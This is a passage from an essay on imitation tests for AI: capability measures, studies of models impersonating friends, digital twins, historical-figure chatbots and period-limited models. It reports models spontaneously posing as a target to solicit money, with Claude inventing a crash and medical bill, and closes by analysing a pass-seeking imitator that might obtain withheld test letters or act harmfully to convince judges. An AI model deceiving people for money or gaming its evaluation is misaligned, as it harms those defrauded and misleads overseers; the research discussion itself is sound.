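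The announcements have had little effect on AI research. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, contrasts the test's place in nearly every AI textbook with the muted response to reports that programs have passed it. The simpler explanation for the response to Eugene Goostman is that the result deserved little attention, though researchers could also be raising the standard whenever a machine succeeds. GPT-4.5's pass deserved more attention because it showed that a machine could reliably deceive ordinary people in short conversations, which no earlier system had done under comparable conditions. A pass under the wager's rules would show that a machine can do this for two hours while a judge looks for mistakes. Either pass would be a milestone in imitation, and the longer one would also be evidence of memory and consistent reasoning, but neither would measure how well the machine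 can do a scientist's or an engineer's job.

### Measures that do not depend on seeming human

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people need to complete various tasks, mostly programming or other work on a computer. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released shortly before Jones and Bergen reported GPT-4.5's pass. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

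The horizon therefore grew at least sixteenfold in little more than a year. The exact increase is uncertain, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but neither problem is large enough to cast doubt on the increase itself. A pass rate would not have shown this change, because GPT-4.5 had already beaten the human witnesses in 2025, and a stronger model could hardly be more human than they were in any useful sense. METR's measure does not cover how well a model can pass for a person.

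Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed testing an AI system by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The system would have to choose products, deal with suppliers and customers, and recover from its mistakes. The result is a sum of money, so it doesn't depend on a judge's impression.

The sum is a poor measure of intelligence for other reasons. Few people could multiply their money by ten in a few months, so a failure would not place a system below human level. A system could also succeed by cheating customers or by luck, particularly if many systems try and only the winner gets reported. According to Johnson, Chen and his colleagues object more generally to standards based on profit, because they regard profitability as a possible product of general intelligence and not as part of it. Suleyman's test is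 better suited to the narrower purpose of finding out whether a system can carry out a long practical project with little help.

Forecasters thought turning $100,000 into $1 million would be much harder for an AI than passing as a person. When they gave the wager's test an 85% chance of a pass before 2030, forecasters on a related Metaculus question gave only a 12% chance that an AI would make that much money by the same date. These forecasts are a year old, and AI systems have since become much better at long tasks, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, the forecasts suggest that people who had thought about both tests did not expect an AI that passed as a person to also have this kind of practical ability.

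Metaculus also has a question about when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. This test would remove the main weaknesses of the San Diego games, since the judges would have time and relevant knowledge and would try to expose the machine. In September 2025 the median forecast was April 2029, and the range extended to the end of 2033. This seems to imply a lower chance of a pass before 2030 than the 85% for the wager, perhaps because Kurzweil and Kapor did not require expert judges.

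A long adversarial test is also one of the conditions in Metaculus's question about the arrival of AGI. Requiring other tasks as well avoids the mistake of treating good conversation as sufficient, but a system must still pass as human. A system could do every intellectual job as well as a person and still not count as AGI because its developers had trained it never to claim to be human.

Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues want to stop using human likeness as the standard. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, describes their August 2026 article in *Science*. They propose asking whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable or more dependent, and whether its use benefits society. These questions are more useful than a pass rate to a hospital or school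 deciding whether to adopt a system. But they are much harder to answer with a number, and some of the effects would take years to observe, so Kurzweil and Kapor could hardly have based a bet on them.

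## Imitating a person the judge knows

Kurzweil and Kapor barred judges from knowing the human foils, because a judge who recognized a foil would not have to look for the machine. In several recent tests, the machine instead has to pass for one particular living person, and the judges are that person's friends. PARRY's judges could attribute an odd answer to paranoia, since they had never met the patient, but a friend can compare such an answer with years of conversation.

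### The rules of the Personal Imitation Game

Wellyanto and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, designed the Personal Imitation Game, a version of Turing's man-woman game in which the impersonator imitates one particular person. Three people share a text chat room. The target writes as usual, and the impersonator pretends to be the target. The interrogator sees the other two only as X and Y and has to say which is the target.

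All three players have to know one another, because the interrogator has to compare the messages with what they know of the target, and the impersonator has to know what to imitate.

But shared knowledge can also end the game at once, for example if the interrogator asks what they gave the target for a birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore set a topic for each round, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Players who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic forfeited the round's prize. This rule produces a real conversation but removes a friend's best method of checking who is typing, so the game mainly tests whether friends can recognize someone's manner and way of thinking. If someone posed as your brother to ask for money, you could still ask personal questions.

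A round lasts at most ten minutes, because interrogators in a trial with twenty-minute rounds had always decided within that time. The interrogator and the target win $5 each if the interrogator is right, and otherwise the impersonator wins $10. The prizes give the players the same aims as in Turing's game.

### Friends imitating friends

Ten groups of three friends, all students at one American university, played three rounds each, with each friend taking every role once. Interrogators picked the target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), not detectably better than guessing. This is a poor result for friends who exchanged about 64 messages a round, though they could not ask personal questions and the impersonator also knew the target. In a New Zealand experiment, interrogators also did no better than chance when a man imitated a woman.

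On average, interrogators gave an 80% probability that they were right. They were probably overconfident, because the 95% interval for their accuracy only goes up to 73%. Their confidence was still somewhat informative, averaging 86% when they were right and 72% when they were wrong.

In interviews afterwards, most groups mentioned word choice, typing habits such as typos and emojis, and how conscientious or outgoing a player seemed. They rarely mentioned the target's values and preferences. Wellyanto and colleagues did not check which clues led to correct verdicts, and a popular clue can be a bad one, as colloquial language was in the Finnish test.

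The players also rated how close they were to one another. In the closest group the interrogators were wrong every time, and in the next two they were right every time. Closeness may help the impersonator as much as the interrogator, which would explain these different results. But with only three rounds per group, interrogators who were guessing would be right every time or wrong every time in about a quarter of groups. Interrogators tended to do worse when the impersonator was closer than they were to the target, but this effect was also weak enough to be chance.

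### A machine built from ten years of messages

Wellyanto and colleagues had the machine imitate the paper's lead author. He collected 434,085 messages from 4,637 conversations between 2013 and 2024, including chats with family, friends and people he had met on dating apps. He had written 39% of the messages. He also took a personality test, described his writing habits and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography.

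Whenever a new message appeared in the game, the system searched this archive for the 50 passages closest in meaning to the conversation. It put them in a prompt with the chat so far, the personality scores, the notes on style and the autobiography, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a reply. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model relevant information without changing the network. The software delayed each reply so that it took about 25 seconds, close to the human median of 26.

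The choice of messages made a large difference. An early version that used only his family's WhatsApp chats was polite and reserved, while one that used only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. People write differently to different readers, so an imitation that convinces his mother might not convince his friends.

Gemini's prompt was to imitate the author convincingly, and it did not mention an interrogator, a rival or a way to win. Gemini was therefore closer to a faithful imitator than GPT-4.5 was in the San Diego study.

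### Seven rounds of ten and thirteen of twenty

Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years, took part in pairs. The researchers did not tell them until afterwards that a machine was playing, but when asked just before they were told, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected an AI. In the first round, the machine secretly took the author's place, one friend impersonated him, and the other was the interrogator. The next round was an ordinary one, which helped to keep up the deception. In the last round, the researchers told the two friends that they were playing together, but each friend questioned the real author and the machine in a separate game.

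| Players the interrogator chose between | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human target and human impersonator (the student groups) | Target chosen in 17 of 30 (57%) | 39% to 73% |
| Machine and a friend, both imitating the author | Machine chosen in 7 of 10 (70%) | 40% to 89% |
| The author and the machine | Author chosen in 13 of 20 (65%) | 43% to 82% |

Both of the machine's results are compatible with guessing. The machine may be far better than a friend at imitating the author, or somewhat worse. It needed to win nine of the ten rounds against friends for a significant difference, and with a true win rate of 70% it would succeed only about 15% of the time. Against the machine, the author needed to win 15 of 20 rounds, and with a true win rate of 65% he would succeed about a quarter of the time. The study was therefore likely to miss effects as large as the ones it seemed to find.

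The 7 out of 10 is also easy to misread, because the author was absent and the interrogators were choosing between two imitations. When he was present, they chose the machine in 7 of 20 rounds (35%). Turing's criterion would compare this with how often human impersonators succeed. The students succeeded in 13 of 30 rounds (43%). The machine did slightly worse, but the confidence intervals, 18% to 57% and 27% to 61%, mostly overlap. The students were also imitating different people in front of different judges. A better comparison would have the author's friends impersonate him in rounds where he was present.

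The order of the rounds also causes problems, because by the last one all the interrogators had read the machine's messages and half had practised imitating the author. The author was answering two chats at once, while each copy of the machine had only one. Wellyanto and colleagues did not test Gemini without the archive, so nobody knows how much the ten years of messages contributed. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model now, and a current one might do better.

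The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Several thought the machine had the author's style but overdid it, with too many emojis and the same opening phrase three times. One noticed that it used a favourite expression of his at the start of the chat, when he tends to use it at the end. Another called him incompetent and got no reaction from the machine, though the real author would have argued. This may be partly because the prompt included an instruction to stay on topic. One interrogator recognized the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The machine had the same chance to mention the trip but did not.

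### Acquaintances in three-minute chats

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test at Princeton University, with 12 targets and 114 judges who were at least acquainted with them. Each judge chatted for three minutes with either the real person or a machine and then said whether it was a human or an AI. This is a two-party test, and unlike the author's friends in Illinois, the judges knew they might be talking to a machine.

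| Who was typing | Chats | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 285 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned, with memory | 108 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned, without memory | 93 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 96 | 25% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 90 | 13% |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 93 | 5% |

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples, here the target's own messages. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was more convincing than any of the prompted models, although it was far smaller than the leading models of the time and cost less than $5 to fine-tune. The prompted models tended to be too polished and enthusiastic, while the fine-tuned model's weakness was that it changed the subject or its opinion abruptly.

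The memory was a set of summaries of the target's past, arranged so that the model could go from a general theme to particular events. It made little difference to the pass rate. Judges rated the model as more human when the conversation was about the target's life, but that improvement could be due to chance.

The best machine convinced judges that it was their acquaintance in 44% of its chats. The real person convinced them in only 71%, and by that standard the machine clearly failed. Its success rate is still worrying if the purpose is fraud.

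Shi and colleagues found that judges were better at detecting the machine if they often texted the target or had more experience with AI. Even friends and siblings had difficulty if they rarely texted the target. Knowing someone well in person may therefore help little in a text-based test, because the judge has to know how that person writes.

Judges did well when they asked about current events or about what was happening around the target. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work. The models in this study could not look anything up. A system with web access could now answer many questions about the news, but it would still have trouble with a question about what the target could see out of the window.

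### The same replies, judged by friends and strangers

Every judge in *IMPersona* knew the target at least slightly, so the study can't show how strangers would have done. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave the same replies to judges who knew the target and to strangers. A volunteer contributed 72,652 private messages from about ten years and answered 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about personal opinions. Five systems built on Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, answered the same questions.

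For each question, the judges ranked the six replies by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers who received a basic profile of the volunteer's education, work experience and demographic details.

The friends ranked the real reply first most often, and the real reply did significantly better than the best imitation (p = 0.006). The strangers significantly preferred one of the imitations to the real reply. That imitation came from a system that could look up the volunteer's past messages but was not fine-tuned on the volunteer's style, which was the kind of system friends found least convincing. A system's success with strangers was therefore a poor guide to how it would do with friends.

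This is good evidence that acquaintance matters, but it comes from one volunteer and twelve judges. The judges saw single replies and could not ask follow-up questions. Each judge also ranked many replies, so the p-values overstate how certain it is that the result holds for other judges.

Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, and looking up old messages helped most with opinions. For example, when asked about big cities and small ones, the volunteer chose big cities because you meet all kinds of people there, but the system that relied on fine-tuning alone said that both had their appeal and asked the question back. The most convincing systems combined the two methods. On automatic measures of similarity to the volunteer's wording, adding messages from up to about eight years back helped, but adding older ones made the imitation slightly worse, perhaps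 because people change.

A test can also use a chatbot built from one person's messages without measuring whether it resembles that person. Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*, built chatbots from real people's chat records and asked 236 volunteers to tell a conversation with the bot from a conversation between humans. GPT-4 passed 52% of the time after three turns, 39% after ten and 13% after 110. For the longest version, the model wrote both sides of the first 100 turns, and the volunteers judged only the last ten. The pass rate therefore fell because the bot became less human-like as its own text accumulated, rather than because judges gathered evidence over a long chat. Judges could notice this change without knowing anything about the person being imitated, and the task gave them no reason to reject a bot that sounded like a different person.

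A specific target makes the test harder only if the judge knows the target well. A stranger with a short profile will accept any reply that a person of that age and background might write, so the machine only has to imitate a type of person. A friend can reject a reply that sounds human and fits the profile. A report that a machine passed as a particular person therefore means little unless it includes how well the judges knew that person, and preferably how often they had read that person's messages.

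### Whether the copy would decide as the person does

Even a machine that fooled close friends might not make the choices its target would make. In *AI Automatons*, Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish the form of an imitation (appearance and style) from its content (what the target might say or do). Judges in a short chat see a lot of the form but only a little of the content.

Research on digital twins measures content more directly. A digital twin here is a language model with enough information about one person to answer questions on that person's behalf. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used twins based on people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies in which the people and their twins answered the same questions, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article and attitudes to algorithms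 that select job applicants.

The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20, where 1 would mean that the twins captured the differences between people perfectly and 0 would mean not at all. The twins therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation between people (0.20 squared). Twins that had only demographic facts, such as age, education and political party, reached 0.145, so hundreds of personal answers added little.

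Peng and colleagues also measured how close each twin's answer was to the person's. The twins scored 75%, compared with 73% for a model with no information about the person and 63% for random answers. Answers varied less among the twins than among the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were copying.

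Later results are more encouraging. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They have since revised the paper using Claude Opus 5.5. Given the interviews and other survey answers, the model predicted 73% of a person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Participants matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. A model given only demographic facts got 60%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer.

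The correlation of 0.20 is therefore not a fixed limit for twins. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Park and colleagues mostly asked about familiar subjects such as politics, religion and family, and the interviews gave at least a basis for inferring the answers to about half the questions. The twins had no such help with many of the questions in the 19 studies.

The model was worse at predicting participants' behaviour than their answers. Participants also played five games in which they could share real money or keep it. The interviews and surveys had helped the model predict other answers, but with them it predicted choices in the games no better than it did with demographic facts. It also did no better than guessing the average choice in each game.

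Park and colleagues also replaced the interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but removed each person's way of speaking. Accuracy on the survey only fell from 69.4% to 68.7%, so almost all the useful information was in what people had said. The friends in the Personal Imitation Game, however, relied heavily on how a player typed, so a machine could become much better at convincing them without becoming any better at predicting the target's decisions.

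Shi and colleagues found a case where this difference could do harm. Many models refused when directly asked to pose as the target and deceive someone for money. But when the researchers gave the models an account name for a payment app, they asked for money without being told to. In one example, Claude posed as a son or daughter who had been in a car crash, invented a medical bill of more than $2,000 and asked the mother to help pay it. The model used personal details about the target to make the story convincing, but nothing in those details suggested that the target would cheat a parent.

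## Imitating a historical figure

The friends who judged the machine in Illinois had known the man it imitated for up to thirteen years, and in the last round he answered their questions too. Nobody alive has talked to Napoleon, so a judge can compare a machine's imitation of him only with documents. These are a poor substitute for the man because some of his letters are lost, most of his conversation went unrecorded, and he spent much of his exile on St Helena dictating a flattering account of his career.

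The model was probably trained on the same documents, along with two centuries of biographies and novels about Napoleon. If the judge asks something that Napoleon answered in writing, the model may reproduce his answer. If the question is new, nobody knows what he would have said. Experimenters have mostly avoided this problem by choosing easier targets, such as a living philosopher, guests on a television programme or unnamed writers of a certain period.

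### Picking Dennett's answer from five

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind who was still alive at the time, so that it would imitate him. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking out the good ones. Dennett wrote his answers for the study, so they could not have been in the model's training data.

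Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to find his answer among the five. They succeeded 51% of the time, well below the 80% that Schwitzgebel and colleagues had predicted but well above the 20% expected from guessing. This score is not comparable to the 50% that counts as a pass in a three-party test, where the judge chooses between only two candidates. The experts chose Dennett's answer about four times as often as the average machine answer. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary online participants were close to chance.

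GPT-3 is long obsolete, and a current model would probably fool the experts more often. But the experts read single answers and could not ask follow-up questions, which is one reason not to call the study a Turing test.

### Answering for guests on *Question Time*

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) tested far more targets, with far less information about each, in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*. They used 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians, journalists and other public figures answer the audience's questions. They gave GPT-4 Turbo an audience question and the first paragraph of a panellist's Wikipedia article, and asked it to answer as that person in about 200 words. The researchers only prompted the model, although 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*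 describes it as trained on the programme.

The study compared 520 imitations of 112 people with 520 real answers. In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British people rated the answers on five-point scales, believing that all of them were real. In the table, 0 means no difference, and 1 means that every difference favoured the model.

| What the raters saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
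|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Both answers side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| One answer with the speaker's biography | 0.25 | Not rated | Not rated |

The raters found the imitations more authentic than what the panellists had really said, though the difference was small when they could compare the two. People who knew the speaker well gave similar ratings. The imitations' higher rating for coherence is the least surprising result, because the panellists were speaking live on television. Herbold told 404 Media that the comparison was "a bit unfair" in this respect.

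When Herbold and colleagues attributed a real answer to a different public figure, chosen at random, raters judged it much less authentic than either correctly attributed answers or the model's imitations. But raters in this part of the study could see the speaker's biography, the same paragraph the model had used. An answer written from a biography will naturally fit that biography, perhaps better than a real answer from a politician who disagrees with their party on the question.

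Authenticity ratings also did not show whether an imitation contained the person's real opinion. Raters judged 255 of the 520 imitations to differ in content from the real answer, and those imitations seemed about as authentic as the others. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of the 255. In 13, the model took a different position from the person it was imitating, which suggests that it did so in about 13% of all the imitations. Because the sample was small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 8% to 19%.

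In another 14 of the 50, the model answered the question and the panellist did not. Politicians often avoid questions, so a faithful imitator would sometimes do the same. The model probably gained here from being less like its target, since raters also preferred relevant answers.

The study tested one model, now old, and the raters had no reason to suspect a machine. It is good evidence that people will accept an invented statement as a public figure's own, but weaker evidence that they could not detect the imitations if they tried, because the model's style differed from the panellists'. The panellists used phrases like "I think" far more often, and the model repeated more words from the question.

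### A human posing as Genghis Khan

In a popular video from 2024, language models try to identify a human, reversing the usual roles of the Turing test. Live Science's *'Reverse Turing test' asks AI agents to spot a human imposter* describes the video, which is set in a virtual train compartment. Four language models play Aristotle, Mozart, Leonardo da Vinci and Cleopatra, and Tore Knabe, the virtual reality developer who made the video, plays Genghis Khan. The passengers question one another and then vote on which of them is human.

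When asked about the true measure of a leader's strength, Knabe replied with a line from the film *Conan the Barbarian* about crushing one's enemies and hearing the women lament. Three of the four models voted against him, saying the answer "lacked the nuance and strategic thinking" they would expect from an AI playing the conqueror.

The models correctly identified the human, which was their task. But they had no way to judge whether Knabe imitated Genghis Khan well, and they compared his answer with how a chatbot would play the role. The film line resembles a saying that the Persian historian Rashid al-Din attributed to Genghis Khan about eighty years after Genghis Khan's death. Knabe's crude answer may have been closer to the historical record than a thoughtful speech on statecraft, though a saying written down that late may itself be a legend.

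A human judge could make the same mistake with a different caricature in mind. Someone who knows Genghis Khan mainly from films might prefer the line about lamenting women to a genuine order about postal stations. Judges have stronger expectations of more famous figures, and an imitator trying to pass would do best to satisfy them. Boing Boing suggests repeating the game with characters who are not famous. If the models still identified the human, they would have to be using something other than the character's reputation.

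The video is a demonstration, and its vote isn't usable as data because Knabe scripted the beginning and end of the dialogue and there was only one game. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that he wondered how much was staged and whether the result was cherry-picked.

### Chatbots sold as historical figures

Companies sell similar characters to people who may take them seriously. In 2023, an iPhone app called Historical Figures used GPT-3 to imitate thousands of dead people in conversation. Users posted replies in which the app's version of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and one of the main organisers of the Holocaust, expressed regret for it.

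In Himmler's case, a recording survives of a speech he gave to SS officers at Posen in October 1943, in which he spoke of the extermination of the Jews and called the officers' part in it a page of glory. A chatbot that plays him as apologetic contradicts that speech and misleads the user about how he saw his crimes. Developers train chatbots to avoid offensive statements, which can soften a villain in this way. The remorse is also an anachronism, because Himmler died in 1945 and the model learned what a decent person thinks of the Holocaust from decades of post-war writing.

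A customer has no competing answer for comparison and usually no expert knowledge, so even a poor imitation can succeed. The customer also cannot easily look up whether an answer is sound. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty for students who ask a model what "Victorians" thought about a social problem, and they built a test partly to deal with it.

### Knowledge the character could not have

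Anachronism is easier to test than resemblance to one person, because the tester only needs to know what people believed at the time. Many doctors before the First World War thought a fungus caused beriberi, which is a vitamin deficiency. A model playing one of those doctors should say that a fungus causes the disease.

For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens collected 250 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 on subjects that people now understand differently. One describes sunrise on the moon in rich colours, because no one had yet seen a photograph of a world without an atmosphere. For each passage, they wrote a question that it could answer and put the question to three models: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on passages from the same period.

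Three experts first judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They found this very difficult and often had to do research before deciding. They agreed on 79% of the answers, but they called most answers plausible, so they would have agreed on many by chance. Even people with doctorates in the period had no clear sense of, for example, how prejudiced a writer of 1914 should sound.

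A comparison worked better. New experts saw the three machine answers together with the real passage and had to pick the real one.

| Source of the passage | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Book from 1905 to 1914 | 83 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 45 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |

Guessing would have given 25%, compared with 20% in the Dennett study, so the two scores need adjusting before anyone compares them. Suppose that a judge either recognizes the real text or guesses at random among $k$ choices. If the judge is right in a fraction $a$ of cases, the share they really recognize is

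$$q = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

This gives 39% for the Dennett experts and 41% for the experts on the early twentieth century. The formula is crude, since real judges also have hunches, but it suggests the two tasks were about equally hard.

Prompting alone reproduced period style poorly. Underwood and colleagues also gave GPT-4o passages from the period and asked it to continue them in the same style. A program trained to date prose placed most of the results in the twenty-first century, and twenty example passages worked no better than one. After GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned on about two thousand passages, the program dated its prose to the right period. In the experts' test, where fine-tuning used only about 200 passages, people could still often pick out the real text. A judge who attends only to style can therefore miss modern ideas in prose that has the correct period style.

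Models can also fail by being too careful about dates. Up to 20% of one model's answers contained remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which nobody in 1914 could have written. *Chronologic* includes 62 questions that require later knowledge, to test whether a model can decline to answer or express suitable doubt. A model passes only if it treats the later fact as unknown to the speaker and shows no knowledge of it.

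An answer can also fit a historical figure's period but not the figure's own views. One question in *Chronologic* concerns Thomas Macaulay, the British official whose memorandum argued for English education in India. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, wrote in 1922 that Indians had begun introducing Western education long before the memorandum. A British colonial report of 1882 credits Macaulay instead. Both passages fit the period, but a model that gave the report's answer in Basu's name would misrepresent him.

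### Models trained only on old texts

A developer can keep later knowledge out of a model by training it from scratch only on text from before a certain date. Underwood and colleagues used a small model of this kind, GPT-1914, trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. It matched the style of the period far better than a prompted GPT-4o, but it wrote less coherently.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a larger model with a cut-off of 1913, and tests whether the cut-off works. The researchers gave it descriptions of 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025 and measured how poorly it predicted the wording. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $n$ pieces of text, then

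$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A model that gives every piece of the text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity rose for events after the cut-off in TypewriterLM and other date-limited models, but stayed fairly flat in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary modern model. This is good evidence that the cut-off has an effect, though an average over many events can't rule out a few later facts that slipped in through a reprint or a modern introduction. For *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a date-limited model of classical Chinese, a language model sorted books by date, and any book it misdated could have let in later knowledge.

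*Chronologic* shows what such training gains and loses, using questions that cover the years 1831 to 1930. The questions come with several wrong answers, some factually wrong and others in a modern style. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model assigned its highest probability to a period answer. Talkie 1930 was trained on text up to 1930, and Talkie web, a model of the same size, was trained on web pages.

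| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing to a set subject or form | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie 1930, tuned to follow instructions | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Talkie web | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, a modern model | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

Old text roughly doubled the score on the first two tasks. Qwen did worse than random picking, which would score at least 12.5% because each question had at most seven wrong answers. Qwen must therefore have systematically preferred wrong answers, presumably because many of them sounded modern. But when the models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better than the date-limited ones. Underwood and colleagues found that no model was fully persuasive.

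Developers usually teach a model to converse by training it on examples from modern people or chatbots. For a date-limited model, this could bring back the ideas that the cut-off had removed. TypewriterLM's developers instead took the replies directly from historical documents. Even so, as Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens point out, there are no authentic conversations between a present-day questioner and someone from 1914, so any such chat is partly invented.

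None of these models imitates an individual. GPT-1914 was trained on 26.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and even a prolific writer who left five million words would account for less than 0.1% of that. To imitate one person, a developer would still have to fine-tune or prompt the model with that person's writings.

### Foreign leaders as chatbots

According to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, whom they can't question. The chatbot helps with the profiles that analysts have long written to predict how leaders will behave.

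These targets are alive, but they resemble historical figures to the analyst because they won't answer questions and much of what they say in public serves a political purpose. Unlike historical figures, they will make more decisions, so the agency can check whether its chatbot was right. The Star gives no figures on the chatbot's accuracy. A proper check would record its predictions before each decision, then compare them with those of analysts who had not used it and with the rule that a leader will continue the present policy.

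Such a check is necessary because a virtual leader can sound right and still be wrong, as the *Question Time* imitations often were. In the study by Park and colleagues, long interviews helped a model predict people's survey answers but not what they would do with real money. An analyst may also trust a prediction more after a vivid conversation with a virtual president than after reading the same prediction in a written profile, though this is a guess the agency could test.

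### A test with unpublished letters

If the target is dead, unpublished letters could replace later decisions. Suppose an archive holds the papers of a nineteenth-century foreign minister, including 40 letters that nobody has published or digitised. The experimenters write a short brief for each letter, giving its date, recipient and topic, along with the text of the letter it answers. The machine gets the brief and whatever the minister had written before that date, and writes its own version. Historians of the period who have not seen the letters then read each genuine letter beside its imitation and try to pick the genuine one.

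The main danger is that the model's training data included the letters, perhaps in an old biography that quotes them. The experimenters can check by removing unusual names from the letters and asking the model to fill them in. When the *Chronologic* team did this with obscure books, four models got none of 240 attempts right. Because that team could avoid famous authors, it had an easier task than experimenters imitating a famous person, who must find letters that nobody has quoted. A modern model's training data would also include how the minister's career ended. A date-limited model would lack that information but might write a worse letter.

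The historians should see typed copies of similar length and be unable to look things up, since they could otherwise identify a genuine letter by checking a servant's name. Each pair needs a separate judgment, preferably from a different historian, because 40 verdicts from one person would mostly measure that person's skill.

| Correct out of 40 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 35.2% to 64.8% |
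| 26 | 65% | 49.5% to 77.9% |
| 32 | 80% | 65.2% to 89.5% |

A score of 20 correct out of 40 pairs means the machine has produced good imitations, but 40 pairs are too few to show that the imitations are nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

A score of 26 out of 40 is ambiguous. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from 20, in either direction, about 8% of the time, and the score is just short of the 27 that the conventional threshold requires. It is also realistic, because experts chose the real text at about the same rate in the test with passages from before 1914. They chose it 83 times and the fine-tuned imitation 45 times, which is 65% of the choices between those two. Experimenters who expect such a result should plan for more than 40 pairs.

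With 32 correct, the historians can clearly tell the difference, because guessers would do this well only about once in 11,000 tests. A score of 12 would also show a difference, and might mean that the machine's imitation matched the minister's reputation better than the minister himself did.

For comparison, a skilled writer of pastiche should also get the same briefs and documents, and other historians should judge those 40 pairs. If historians detect the writer 34 times and the machine 26 times, the machine may well be the better forger, even though neither fooled them reliably. If they detect both 26 times, the machine has done about as well as a person can, as far as such a small test can show. A gap of fewer than about eight letters could easily be due to chance.

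Asking historians to choose between two letters mainly tests style, because readers notice style first. To test beliefs, the experimenters could have someone summarize each letter's claims in plain language, then ask the historians which claims are the minister's. A machine might do well on one test and badly on the other.

To test foresight, the experimenters would choose letters in which the minister announces a decision, such as whether he will resign, and leave the decision out of the brief. They would then count how often the imitation announces the same decision. Historians who don't know the outcomes should also predict the decisions, for comparison, because a minister who threatened to resign every year and never did is easy to predict without any model of his character.

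Even a machine that did well on all of this would have imitated only the minister's letters. He chose what to tell each recipient, and the experimenters can't use any letters he burned. The test also wouldn't show how he would have behaved in a live conversation, where an interrogator could press him on an evasive answer, or what he would have thought about a question that first arose after his death.

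## A machine told to pass as a dictator

In the test with a foreign minister's unpublished letters, the experimenters must keep the letters from the machine. But if the machine's only task is to convince the historians, it has a reason to get them anyway.

The problem is more serious if the target is a worse man. Suppose a capable AI system's only task is to pass as a particular dictator who had millions of people killed. The system might do harm because it acts as he would have. It might also do something he never did, because that helps convince the judge.

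### Two objectives

In a situation $s$, which includes the conversation so far and everything the system is able to do, a faithful imitator takes the action $a$ that the target would most probably take:

$$a_{\text{faithful}} = \arg\max_a P(\text{the target does } a \mid s)$$

A pass-seeking imitator takes the action that is most likely to produce the right verdict:

$$a_{\text{pass}} = \arg\max_a P(\text{the judge says "this is he"} \mid s, a)$$

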